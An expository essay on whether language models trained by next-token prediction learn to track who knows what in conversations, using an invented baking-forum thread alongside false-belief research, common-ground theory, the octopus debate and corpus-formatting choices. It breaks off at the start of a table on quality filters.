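# Learning from observed interaction: what conversations and forum threads teach language models about other minds

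## What it means to learn from other people's conversations

A large language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use these estimates to build their answers one small piece at a time. Developers train these models on very large collections of writing, which include conversations from chat logs, comment sections, and forum threads. The people in a conversation rarely all know the same things. One may know the facts while another is wrong about them and a third hasn't heard them yet. Whether a model can learn to keep track of these differences depends on how it learns and on what the text of a conversation records.

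### Predicting the next token

The small piece is a token, a short string of characters. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one may split, so that "sourdough" becomes "sour" and "dough". During pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through the collected text and at every position gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training program then checks which token really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the penalty would have been slightly smaller, and moves on. The probability of a whole text is the product of all these steps:

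P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each x is a token, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula has no term for people or for what they know, and the program scores every token the same way, whether it is a comma or part of a lie. If a model learns anything about who knows what, it does so because that helped lower the penalty.

A model that has only been pre-trained is called a base model. Developers usually then post-train it, using worked examples, human preferences or rewards to turn it into an assistant that answers users.

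When a base model trains on a conversation, it predicts everyone's turns, including the question, the reply, and the thanks or insult that follows. It isn't any of the participants, and it never takes a turn of its own. If it gives most of its probability to the wrong word, no one in the conversation is puzzled or corrects it, because they finished talking long ago. The training program records the penalty, and the next prediction starts from what the person actually wrote.

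### A thread about bread

The running example is an invented thread among three people. Ana posts on a baking forum that her bread does not rise. She believes her yeast is good and says so in the post. Ben asks what date is on the packet. Ana checks and replies that the yeast has expired. Then Cal, who has read only Ana's first post, advises her to knead the dough longer.

A person's epistemic state is what that person knows, believes, doubts or has not heard at a given moment. In four short posts the epistemic states of Ana, Ben and Cal come apart:

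| After | Ana | Ben | Cal | Someone who has read the whole thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post 1: Ana asks for help | Believes her yeast is good | Knows that Ana trusts her yeast | Knows that Ana trusts her yeast | Knows that Ana is wrong about the yeast |
| Post 2: Ben asks for the date | Knows that Ben wants the date | Does not know the date | Has not read this post | Knows what Ana will find on the packet |
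| Post 3: Ana reports the date | Knows the yeast has expired | Knows it too, if he comes back to read | Has only Ana's first word on the yeast | Knows that Ana has corrected herself |
| Post 4: Cal advises kneading | Can guess that Cal missed her correction | Can guess the same, if he is still reading | Still has only Ana's first word | Can guess that Cal stopped after post 1 |

The last column is the fullest, but some of it is guesswork. Nobody in the thread says that Cal stopped reading. A reader infers this because his advice ignores the yeast, but the inference could be wrong. Cal might have read everything and still think the dough needs more work.

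A model that predicts the thread from left to right lacks some of the information in that column early in the thread. When it predicts Ana's first post, it has no information about the date. By the time it reaches Cal's post, its input includes the fact that the yeast has expired, which Cal doesn't know.

### Maxi and the chocolate

Psychologists have studied this situation for decades, mostly in children. They use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and to use those states to explain or predict what people do. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, note that researchers still dispute whether this ability involves a theory, but that the phrase at least captures the idea that people understand one another through a coherent set of desires, beliefs and intentions.

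The standard test comes from a 1983 paper by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) retells the story. Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, and Maxi goes out to the playground. While he is away, his mother eats a piece and puts the rest in a green cupboard. When Maxi comes home, where will he look for the chocolate?

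He will look in the blue cupboard, because he believes it is there. Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children aged three to nine. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly both times, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, the children in the middle group had forgotten the original place in only about a fifth of the cases where they answered wrongly.

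In the next part of the stories, the boy wants either to tell a friend truthfully where the object is or to mislead a rival about it. Because he is mistaken about the location, his honest answer would send the friend to the wrong place, and his lie would send the rival to the right one. Children who had understood where he would search also correctly predicted what he would say 85% of the time, which suggests that they were reasoning from his belief and had not just learned to name the first location.

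Maxi's belief has to be false because otherwise a child could predict where he will look without thinking about his mind. If Maxi had stayed in the kitchen and watched, knowing where the chocolate is would be enough. Younger children who fail do not answer at random. Wellman and colleagues, who pooled 178 studies, describe three-year-olds as typically naming the place where the chocolate really is, and found that preschoolers as a group move from below chance to above it as they get older. Children who fail answer from their own knowledge as if Maxi shared it. A reader who expected Cal to mention the expired yeast would be making the same error.

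A child who fails the task may still have a notion of belief. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child also has to follow two characters through a narrative, realise that one of them could not have seen the switch, and remember both where the chocolate was and where it is now. Experimenters therefore add control questions, such as where the chocolate really is, and often exclude the answers of children who get these wrong.

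A pass can also mislead, because anyone who always names the first location will get every false-belief story right. A careful test therefore includes true-belief versions, in which the character watches the move and should look in the new place. Children sometimes fail these versions, which would be strange if they understood belief. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) found that the difficulty disappeared when they modified the tasks, and they take this as support for the usual reading of the false-belief results.

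The test is easy to give to a language model, which can answer by predicting the next word, as it did in training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give a model the story without its last word and compare the probabilities it assigns to the two locations. Their set has 12 stories in 16 versions each, for 192 items. The character either sees the object being moved or is absent. The last sentence is about either where the character "thinks" the object is or where the character goes to get it. The order in which the story mentions the two locations also varies, so that a model can't succeed by always picking the one mentioned most recently.

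Cal is in roughly Maxi's position, except that a narrator tells readers Maxi left the room, whereas readers of a forum thread must work out from the posts who was absent and for which part.

### Common ground and the people outside it

Following a conversation requires knowing what each person knows and what they think the others know, because people rely on both. In *Using language*, Clark (1996) uses the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and suppositions that people believe they share.

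Common ground requires people to know that they share information, not just to have the same information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates the difference with an example about emails. Betty writes to Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, and sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither knows that the other does. If she had written to them in the same email, her visit would be common ground, and Fred could say to Barney, "shall we take her to lunch?" without explaining whom he meant.

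One exact definition says that a fact is common ground for a group if everyone has the information, everyone has the information that everyone has it, and so on without end. This can't describe what goes on in anybody's head, because it involves too many propositions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 for two people over just the first four levels, and more than 11,000 for ten people. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking instead for a shared basis, an event that each person knows about and that shows each of them both the fact and that the others know about the event too. An agreement made face to face is a good basis, but a forum post is a poor one. Ana's report about the date would be a good basis if everyone had read it and could tell that the others had, but she can't be sure that even Ben came back.

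In conversation, people build common ground through grounding acts, which are moves that show or test understanding, such as "uh-huh" or "which one?". Writing rules out many of them. Clark observes that a listener can murmur "uh-huh" in the middle of a speaker's sentence because the two can hear each other, and that most written settings don't allow this. Strangers on a baking forum already have much in common because they belong to the same community, so they can assume that the others know what yeast does. But they have to learn about one another's kitchens from the thread.

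Clark also classifies the people around an utterance by their role in it. If Alan asks Barbara whether she has seen his dog run past, Alan is the speaker and Barbara is the addressee. Connie is in the conversation too, but Alan isn't asking her, so she is a side participant. Damon, who can hear them but isn't part of the conversation, is an overhearer. Clark calls him a bystander if Alan and Barbara can see that he is there, and an eavesdropper if he listens without Alan knowing.

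When Alan asks Barbara a question, he has to word it so that she can understand it and Connie, who is also part of the conversation, can follow what he is asking. Clark and Carlson (1982) go further in *Hearers and speech acts* and claim that with every utterance in a group, the speaker both asks or promises the addressee something and informs all the participants that he has done so. Alan doesn't have to make himself clear to Damon, who is only overhearing, and may even try to shut him out by asking about "you-know-what".

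An experiment suggests that speakers treat side participants differently from overhearers, even when both have had the same information. In *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992), one student, the director, described 12 abstract figures so that a partner could put them in order. After six rounds, the pair had shortened their descriptions to phrases like "stair climber". The director then started again with a second partner. The first round with the new partner took an average of 70 seconds if that partner had sat silently at the director's table during the earlier rounds as a side participant, 128 if they had watched the figures and heard everything over a video link in the next room, 217 if they had listened in the same room without seeing the figures, and 196 if they had been elsewhere on an unrelated task.

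Partners who had sat at the table and partners who had watched over a video link had all seen the figures and heard every word, and the directors knew this. Yet pairs took nearly twice as long when the partner had watched by video and so had not been part of the conversation. The groups were small, with eight trios in each condition, and the video-link students came from a different university, although the four sets of directors had performed alike until the partners changed. Partners who had overheard the conversation without seeing the figures did no measurably better than partners who knew nothing about it.

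Forums blur these roles. Ana's first post is addressed to anyone who bakes, rather than to one person. Ben's question is for Ana. Cal may join in, like a side participant, but a side participant at a table has normally heard what came before, and Cal skipped half of it. Other people read the thread and never post. A language model in pre-training is even further removed from the conversation, and Madureira and Schlangen (2024), in *It Couldn't Help But Overhear*, call it an overhearer by design.

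Being outside a conversation can also be an advantage. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of the scene in which Hamlet kills Polonius through a wall hanging. Gertrude knows that Polonius is hiding there and that Hamlet is unaware of it. The audience follows all of this, so it knows more than Hamlet does about who knows what. But Shakespeare arranged the scene for an audience, whereas Ana, Ben and Cal did not write with later readers in mind, and a model has only their four posts to go on.

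What do models learn from text like this about who knows what? How does their position compare with that of people, including children, who listen in on other people's conversations? And what did Ana, Ben and Cal know about one another that models couldn't learn from any number of such threads, because none of the three wrote it down?

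## Why predicting the next turn can require a model of the speaker

Suppose a model is predicting the bread thread and has reached Cal's name above the fourth post. If it predicts the post as though Cal had read Ana's report about the yeast, it will give most of its probability to advice such as buying a new packet, and its penalty will be high when Cal recommends kneading. A model that allows for the chance that Cal stopped reading after the first post gets a lower penalty. What people know affects what they write, so a model can lower its penalty by estimating what they know.

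### From beliefs to text

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, turns this into a general argument. It starts from how text comes about, and borrows a picture of action from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A person has beliefs B about how the world is and desires D about how it should be. Together these lead to an intention I, such as getting someone else to know or do something, and the intention leads to an utterance U:

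P(B, D, I, U) = P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(U | I)

Ana believes that her yeast is good and wants her bread to rise. She therefore intends to get other bakers to suggest causes, and she writes her post. A training corpus contains only the post. Her beliefs, desires and intention are latent variables, quantities that shape a text without appearing in it. The model learns to imitate the distribution of posts alone, which is the sum of that product over every combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that could lie behind a post:

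P(U) = Σ P(B, D) × P(I | B, D) × P(U | I)

Whichever of these combinations best fit the opening words of a text should count for more when the model predicts the rest. Andreas's example is a sentence that begins by offering the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly anyone believes this, and most writing about root vegetables is a poor guide to how the sentence will continue. A good prediction depends on what else a believer in sentient rutabagas probably believes.

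Andreas claims that the language models of 2022 sometimes form approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text they are predicting, and of people mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations cause what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions cause what that person writes. The causal claim needs separate evidence, because a model could contain information about an author that never affects its output.

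One case in the paper provides both kinds of evidence. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a small model on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit in the model tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and its value predicted with 92% accuracy whether the rating was favourable. When the researchers fixed the unit at its highest or lowest value, the model wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. Andreas also tested both claims on an invented encyclopedia whose authors hold conflicting beliefs.

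A reviewer's verdict is easy to infer because much of the review points to it. Andreas also gives an example of a model failing at a harder task. Given a sentence in which the writer says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, a GPT-3 model from OpenAI generated a continuation in which she always made it for them when they were a child. Either sentence is plausible alone, but nobody with a single set of memories would write both.

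The account simplifies where text comes from. Andreas acknowledges that people write some text with no particular intention and that automated programs write some of it. Threads complicate the account further because the author changes from post to post.

### Keeping the speakers apart

To predict a thread well, a model needs to keep a separate estimate for each person and use the right one for the next post, based on the name above it.

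An example with invented numbers shows how much a model of the speaker can improve prediction. On a baking forum, 30% of posters are experts and the rest are novices. The word "autolyse", the bakers' term for letting flour and water rest before kneading, appears in an expert's first post with probability 0.8 and in a novice's with probability 0.2. Each poster then answers a question, giving either the right answer or one particular wrong answer. Experts give the right answer with probability 0.9 and novices with probability 0.3. Ben's first post contains the word and Ana's doesn't.

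Bayes' rule gives the chance that Ben is an expert:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Ben's next claim is therefore right with probability 0.63 × 0.9 + 0.37 × 0.3 ≈ 0.68. The same steps for Ana give a probability of 0.06 / 0.62 ≈ 0.10 that she is an expert and 0.36 that her next claim is right. If the names are removed and Ben and Ana are equally likely to speak next, the best prediction is the average, 0.52.

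The penalty is easiest to compare in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, so an outcome given a probability of one half has a penalty of exactly 1 bit. If a claim is right with probability p and the model also gives it probability p, the expected penalty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

| What the model has to go on | Chance that the writer is an expert | Chance that the next claim is right | Expected penalty |
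|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's name | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.91 bits |
| Ana's name | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.94 bits |
| No name | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.00 bits |

The average penalty is about 0.92 bits with names and 1.00 without them, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Names therefore reduce the penalty by about 0.08 bits per claim. The name "Ben" is not informative by itself, and "user17" would work just as well. The label is useful because it connects the next claim to an earlier post by the same person, which is why removing names from a corpus matters.

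If the model could identify experts with certainty, the average penalty would fall to 0.73 bits. One technical term therefore provides less than a third of the possible saving. More posts from Ben would narrow the gap if they gave evidence about his expertise.

A model could predict equally well in this example without representing expertise. It could learn a rule that people who have written "autolyse" are right 68% of the time, and its penalty would be the same. This approach requires many more rules when there are many clues and many things to predict. If 20 habits of writing distinguish experts from novices, and expertise affects 50 features of later posts, a model that links each habit directly to each feature needs 1,000 associations. A model that first estimates expertise needs 20 links into that estimate and 50 out of it. The estimate also applies to pairings of habit and feature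 that never occurred in training. This is a reason to expect latent variables in a model with limited capacity, but not a guarantee.

Expertise is fairly stable, whereas what someone has heard can change with every post, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose half of the people who reply late to Ana have read only her first post, and 40% of them advise kneading, compared with 10% of those who have read everything. When Cal advises kneading, the chance that he has read only the first post rises from 0.5 to 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. A model with the same estimate would give more probability to a next post that points Cal to Ana's correction. To make that estimate, it has to keep what is true of the yeast separate from what Cal has heard about it, as a child does when correctly predicting where Maxi will search.

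### The octopus on the cable

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. Bender and Koller define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke. Understanding is inferring the intent from the expression. A corpus contains expressions without intents, so they conclude that a system cannot learn the relation from it. In Andreas's terms, they deny that anyone could infer I from U with only examples of U.

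They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable, which makes him an eavesdropper in Clark's sense. He knows no English but is very good at finding statistical patterns, and he eventually learns to predict B's replies very accurately. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

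As long as A chats about her day, she may not notice that the octopus is answering in B's place. But one day she sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never come across a rope or a coconut, so he repeats what B used to say to similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" Later a bear chases A, who has only some sticks, and the octopus can't help when she asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller think listening for longer wouldn't help, because people keep forming new intents about new situations, and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

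The story raises two issues: whether the octopus can connect the word "coconut" with coconuts, and whether his replies would expose him as an impostor. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) addresses only the first, and sets comprehension and communication aside. Results from a larger model soon counted against Bender and Koller on the second. They had tried the bear question on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got nothing useful. They also held that no model trained purely on text could do simple arithmetic. But *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020) reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen put several of their prompts to the larger GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable advice about bears.

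Michael doesn't think this is conclusive, because GPT-3's training data almost certainly included advice on handling wildlife, while B would have had to think of something new. In an online discussion that Michael quotes, Bender said the story is meant to show what the octopus's input lacks, whether or not the octopus fools anyone.

Michael objects to the inference from "the meaning is not in the data" to "nobody can learn it from the data". The same inference would rule out learning any latent variable, yet statisticians recover hidden states from observations alone, at least when they have assumed the right kind of model. Naming those states takes further information, but not much. Michael imagines an octopus who has learned from text where every colour word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, but doesn't know what the words refer to. When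 he comes ashore, A shows him what "light", "warm" and "saturated" look like. He can then pick out lavender, though nobody has shown it to him. Michael says the octopus learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

Experiments with words and pictures support this. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review one in which Aho and colleagues gave a program some words already paired with images, then had it match two new words to two new images. The program chose the pairing in which the new words' similarities to the known words best matched the new images' similarities to the known images. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, where guessing would give 50%. In another study, Schnaus and colleagues used no known pairs and classified 51% of images correctly among ten categories, where chance is 10%. If the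 similarities among a set of objects resemble those among the words, the octopus has some evidence about which object a word refers to, although Bender and Koller had written that he could not pick it out.

Bender and Koller thought that a model trained only on Java programs could never learn what the programs do when they run. Others pointed out that programmers write tests, which often state what a function returns for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that such tests could teach a model what the code does, but only if a developer equips the model to recognise them. Michael replies that this may not be necessary, since predicting the next token of a test often means working out the function's output.

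Statements like these are called assertions, and how much a model can learn from them depends on the language. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* that assertions are enough to reproduce relations of meaning when every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. If the value can change with context, the task may be uncomputable. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on form alone learn to evaluate expressions in a context-independent language of logic. The models had difficulty with a context-dependent version, and the researchers found a similar problem in natural language.

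Two phrases for the same thing are not always interchangeable in a report of what someone believes. If Ana thinks that her yeast is good, but it has expired, then "Ana thinks that the expired yeast is good" misrepresents her, even though "her yeast" and "the expired yeast" refer to the same packet.

The octopus is better placed to learn about the islanders' knowledge of each other than about coconuts. The cable is their only link, so he has heard everything that A ever told B. If A has never mentioned the catapult, he can reasonably predict that B won't ask about it. He misses what each of them sees on their own island, just as any reader of text misses the private information behind a turn. But the islanders tell, ask and correct each other in the messages, and those exchanges determine much of what each has heard.

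### What an ideal model would contain

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, answer Bender and Koller with a proof about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat". In their ideal model, probabilities perfectly match those of the source of its text. They show that, if the writers behave in certain ways, the entailments can be worked out from those probabilities.

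In the simplest version, writers choose at random, with equal probability, among all the sentences that they believe. Someone has just written that John has at least two cats. This person must also believe that John has a cat, so that sentence is exactly as likely to come next as a repetition of the one before. "John has at least three cats" is less likely, because only some of the people who wrote the first sentence believe it. Hence x entails y exactly when

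P(x, then y) = P(x, then x)

People don't pick true sentences at random, so the main theorem uses a more realistic writer, named after the philosopher Paul Grice. Gricean speakers want to tell their listener something new and to be brief. For a speaker with beliefs w, the probability of a text z is proportional to

exp(α × information(z, w) − cost(z))

Here the information is how much closer z brings the listener to w, the cost can be the length of z, and α sets how much being informative counts. Under these conditions x entails y exactly when

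P(x, then y) / P(x, then stop) = P(y, then y) / P(y, then stop)

On the right, a speaker who has just said y says it again. The listener learns nothing from the repetition, so its probability relative to stopping depends only on the effort of saying it. If x entails y, then saying y after x is equally uninformative and takes the same effort, so the two sides match. If y adds something to x, the speaker has more reason to say it. According to a later correction to the paper, the two sides can also match when y nearly contradicts x, so the test can give false positives.

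The proof assumes that each text has one speaker, whose beliefs are complete and don't change during the text, and a listener who takes in every sentence the first time. The bread thread violates all of these assumptions. Ana changes her mind between her first and second posts, Ben doesn't know the date on the packet and asks, and Cal has missed half of what the others wrote. The theorem also averages over everyone who might have written a text, so it recovers a relation between sentences but does not determine what Ana believes.

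A more general result in the same paper drops the assumptions about speakers. Any relation of meaning is recoverable in principle as long as a difference in meaning always changes the probability of some text. This condition is weak, but the proof gives no method for recovering the relation, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out. The same reasoning applies to minds. Text can help an ideal model decide between two accounts of what Cal has read if, and only if, the accounts give some possible post different probabilities.

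### What a trained model picks up

Real models learn from limited data. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that using sentence counts to apply their test to four-word sentences would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. For ten-word sentences, it would take about 10¹⁷.

A model can do better than counting because it generalises from the sentences it has seen to others like them. In a miniature language with seven utterances, a simple model predicted each utterance from the previous two. It distinguished entailed pairs from other pairs better than raw counts did. But the test depends on how likely someone is to say the same sentence twice in a row. Such repetition is rare in ordinary text, so a model can get these cases badly wrong and still have a low average penalty. The researchers therefore doubted that the large models of the time would pass.

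Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, applied the test to ordinary English sentences, using models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. The scores separated entailed pairs from the rest well above chance but far from perfectly, and on the four general collections of sentences, models that predicted text better also separated the pairs better. But on those collections the models gave entailed sentences a higher probability than others, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts, since it assumes that people avoid saying what they have already implied.

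The likely explanation is that people are more repetitive than Gricean speakers. Sentences that followed from the five before them made up 0.24% of the researchers' sample from Wikipedia, 0.82% from the question-and-answer site Yahoo! Answers and 1.88% from a collection of news articles. They estimate that speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one such sentence in 10,000. About 44% of the cases were repetitions, as when a reviewer complains that a beer contained a lemon and then adds that it was a lemon, not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. When the researchers modelled speakers who repeat things in case the listener missed them, this could not account for the reversal, but drawing conclusions at the end of an explanation might. They say the models' errors could also be responsible.

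These models had therefore learned something about entailment from prediction, in a form that the theorem did not anticipate. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence that models can go beyond surface patterns. They described invented languages whose rules go against common patterns in ordinary text to several models, and gave no examples of the desired output. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it. The shifts in output were weaker in Llama, which they included as a base model. This counts against the view that models only reproduce words that tend to occur together, but following a stated rule is a different task from working out what Cal has missed.

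How strongly training pushes a model towards tracking speakers also depends on how often doing so improves its predictions. In the example with Ben and Ana, knowing who was speaking reduced the penalty on one claim by 0.08 bits. If such a choice comes up once in every thousand tokens, the average reduction is 0.00008 bits per token, so a model could have an excellent average penalty without tracking speakers. Tracking them would still lower the penalty slightly, and a larger model with more training may learn to do it after learning patterns that occur more often.

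Andreas also argues that a model might miss an author's state, even where tracking it would help, because it is hard to learn a latent variable without ever seeing its value. In decades of work on learning grammar from unlabelled sentences, programs have often settled on the wrong structure, but a few dozen labelled examples improved them dramatically. Andreas suggests that even a small number of documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might similarly improve language models.

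## How much conversation reaches the training data, and in what form

How much a model gains from tracking speakers depends on how much of its training text is conversation and whether that text still shows who was answering whom. For the leading commercial models, outsiders know little about either. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model's documentation describes its training data only as trillions of tokens with a focus on technical subjects, coding and general knowledge. Most of the evidence therefore comes from corpora published by research groups and from a few models whose developers described their data.

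### The share of conversation

Most training corpora start from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's collection of more than 300 billion web pages. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned subset of it, about 200 billion tokens, into 24 formats. They had large language models label example pages, then trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify the whole subset. Comment sections and discussion forums made up 8.3% of the subset, transcripts of speech such as interviews and court hearings 2.5%, and question-and-answer sites such as Stack Exchange 0.8%. The largest format was the personal blog, at 22.9%.

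These figures are approximate. Each page gets a single label for its most prominent format, so a blog post with a dozen comments counts as a blog. But a comment section counts in full even if forty readers react to a news story without replying to each other. The small program agreed with the large model on about 92% of the pages where the large model was confident, and on about 80% for the format it handled worst.

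Some developers also add conversations from a separate source. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, of which 89 billion, or 2.9%, come from the discussion site Reddit. Dolma's web pages include forums too. If those pages have the same mix of formats as the corpus Wettig and colleagues sorted, they contain roughly 225 billion tokens of comments and forum posts, more than twice the Reddit part.

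*The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports that conversation made up about half of the training data for two Google models of 2022, PaLM and LaMDA, though the LaMDA figure is a rough estimate. The share was much smaller for two later models, Meta's LLaMA (2%) and the paper's own Falcon models (5%). These percentages count only sources that developers added for their conversations, so a model listed at zero, such as GPT-3, may still have trained on forum pages from the web.

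The largest Falcon model trained on about as much conversation as LaMDA, but among far more text of other kinds. Conversation made up half of LaMDA's 340 billion training tokens, or 170 billion, and about 5% of Falcon's 3.5 trillion, or 168 billion.

Almazrouei and colleagues also trained small models after replacing between 1% and 100% of the web text in their training data with conversations from sources such as Reddit, film subtitles and chat logs. Scores on general tests never rose significantly, but they held up better than when books or technical documents replaced the web text. This may be because conversations are more varied, or because people in them ask and answer questions much as the tests do. The tests covered common sense and science, so they did not measure whether the models had become better at following who knew what.

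### From a tree to a line of text

A thread on a site like Reddit is a tree. Ana's first post is the root. Ben and Cal each reply to it, and Ana replies to Ben's question with her report about the date. A language model trains on a single sequence of tokens, so developers have to flatten the tree or split it up.

Developers can turn a branching thread into linear text by following a path from the first post to a reply that no one answered. If they take several paths from a thread, they repeat its early posts, but taking only one discards the other branches. For OPT, a 2022 model, Meta's developers kept only the longest chain of comments in each thread, which reportedly removed 66% of their Reddit data.

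For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues compared three formats by training models of 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on each:

- Single posts, in which every post and comment is a separate document.
- Partial threads, in which comments from one thread form a dialogue, up to a limited depth, and the post that started the thread is a separate document.
- Full threads, in which the first post and all the comments form one document, with indentation to show which comment answers which.

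Single posts gave the best scores, and Dolma uses them. The researchers suspect that the other formats introduced clutter, such as artificial layout and short, repetitive comments, but left this for later work. Their tests included science questions, everyday physical reasoning and working out what a pronoun refers to, all of which a model can do well on without having seen one person answer another.

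Almazrouei and colleagues, who developed Falcon, kept the tree structure of conversations. They wrote out the whole tree, finishing each branch before starting the next. Language models like Falcon use attention to draw on earlier tokens when they predict the next one, and a mask can block some of those tokens. Here the mask lets the model use only the posts above the current one on the same branch, so the model trains on every path without repeating any post. In brief experiments, the researchers found no benefit on general tests.

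The bread thread comes out differently in each format, even before any filter removes posts:

| Format | What the model trains on | What remains of who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| Single posts (Dolma) | Four separate documents | One writer trusts her yeast and one has found that it expired, but nothing shows that they are the same person |
| Partial threads (tested for Dolma) | Ana's first post; Ben's question with Ana's report; Cal's advice | Ben asks for the date and gets it, but Ana's earlier belief is in another document, and so is the post that Cal is answering |
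| Longest chain (OPT) | Ana's first post, Ben's question and Ana's report | Ana learns that she was wrong, but Cal is missing |
| Full thread (tested for Dolma) | All four posts, with indentation | Ana learns that she was wrong, and Cal's advice ignores this |
| Tree with a mask (Falcon) | All four posts, with Ben's question and Ana's report hidden when the model predicts Cal's | Ana learns that she was wrong, and Cal's advice follows naturally from her first post |

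The full thread is the only form in which the model predicts Cal's advice with Ana's report already in its input, so it is the only one that requires the model to allow for what Cal has missed. Falcon's mask hides the posts that Cal skipped, so the model can predict his advice from Ana's first post alone. This makes Cal easier to predict, but it also removes a reason to learn to separate what is true of the yeast from what Cal believes about it.

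The mask also leaves out other branches, which people often read. Suppose Ben writes to Cal, "See above, her yeast has expired." His reply belongs to Cal's branch, so the mask hides Ana's report, which is a few lines up in the full thread, and the model has to predict Ben's news without seeing how he knows it. Neither research group tested its formats on questions about what people know, so the case for full threads is based only on what each format contains.

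### Names, times and short replies

Even a full thread shows Ana's change of mind only if usernames link her two posts. The appendix on Dolma's thread formats explains the indentation but doesn't mention usernames or timestamps.

The rules that developers use to clean web text may also remove names from forum pages on the open web. Dolma's rules delete any paragraph that does not end in punctuation, and they treat any text before a line break as a paragraph. They also delete paragraphs that repeat text found elsewhere in the corpus. Soldaini and colleagues give the example of a byline that appears under all of an author's articles. Forums often put the poster's name and the date on a line of their own, and both rules could apply to such a line. The researchers in these studies did not count how often this happens. When it does, the posts remain in order, but nothing marks where one person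 stops and the next begins.

Programs that extract text from web pages also discard reply links and much of the layout. If a forum uses indentation to show that Cal is answering Ana, the extracted text may show only that his post comes after hers.

Timestamps matter because posts in a flattened tree may not appear in the order people wrote them. Falcon's method places Cal's advice after Ana's report because his branch comes second, and without timestamps the text is the same whether he posted before or after her. If he posted at ten past nine and she reported the date at half past, he could not have known about it. If he posted at noon, he could have read her report, but either missed it or disagreed with it.

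Other rules remove whole posts. In Dolma's Reddit data, Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments shorter than 500 characters (about 90 words) and opening posts shorter than 400. They also dropped comments with a score below three (upvotes minus downvotes), partly because low scores are more common deep inside a thread.

These rules tend to remove grounding acts such as Ben's question. "What date is on the packet?" has 27 characters, and Ana's answer would be almost as short, so the rules would remove both. Her first post would stay if she described her recipe at some length, and Cal's advice would stay if he explained his kneading technique in detail and three people liked it. The corpus would then contain Ana's mistaken belief and Cal's unhelpful answer, but not the exchange that corrected her.

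Dolma's length rule for comments applies only to its Reddit data, so forum pages from the web may keep short replies that end in punctuation. Still, the developers chose the Reddit data for its conversations, and their rules removed most of what distinguishes a conversation from a collection of short essays.

### What quality filters favour

After basic cleaning, developers often score the remaining pages for quality and keep the best. Wettig and colleagues studied two such filters. FineWeb-Edu is a small model trained to predict a larger model's ratings of how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext uses words and pairs of words to find pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

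The researchers also trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on each test. The tests included MMLU, which consists of exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

| Share of the corpus (%) | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext | Mixture tuned for MMLU | Mixture tuned for HellaSwag |
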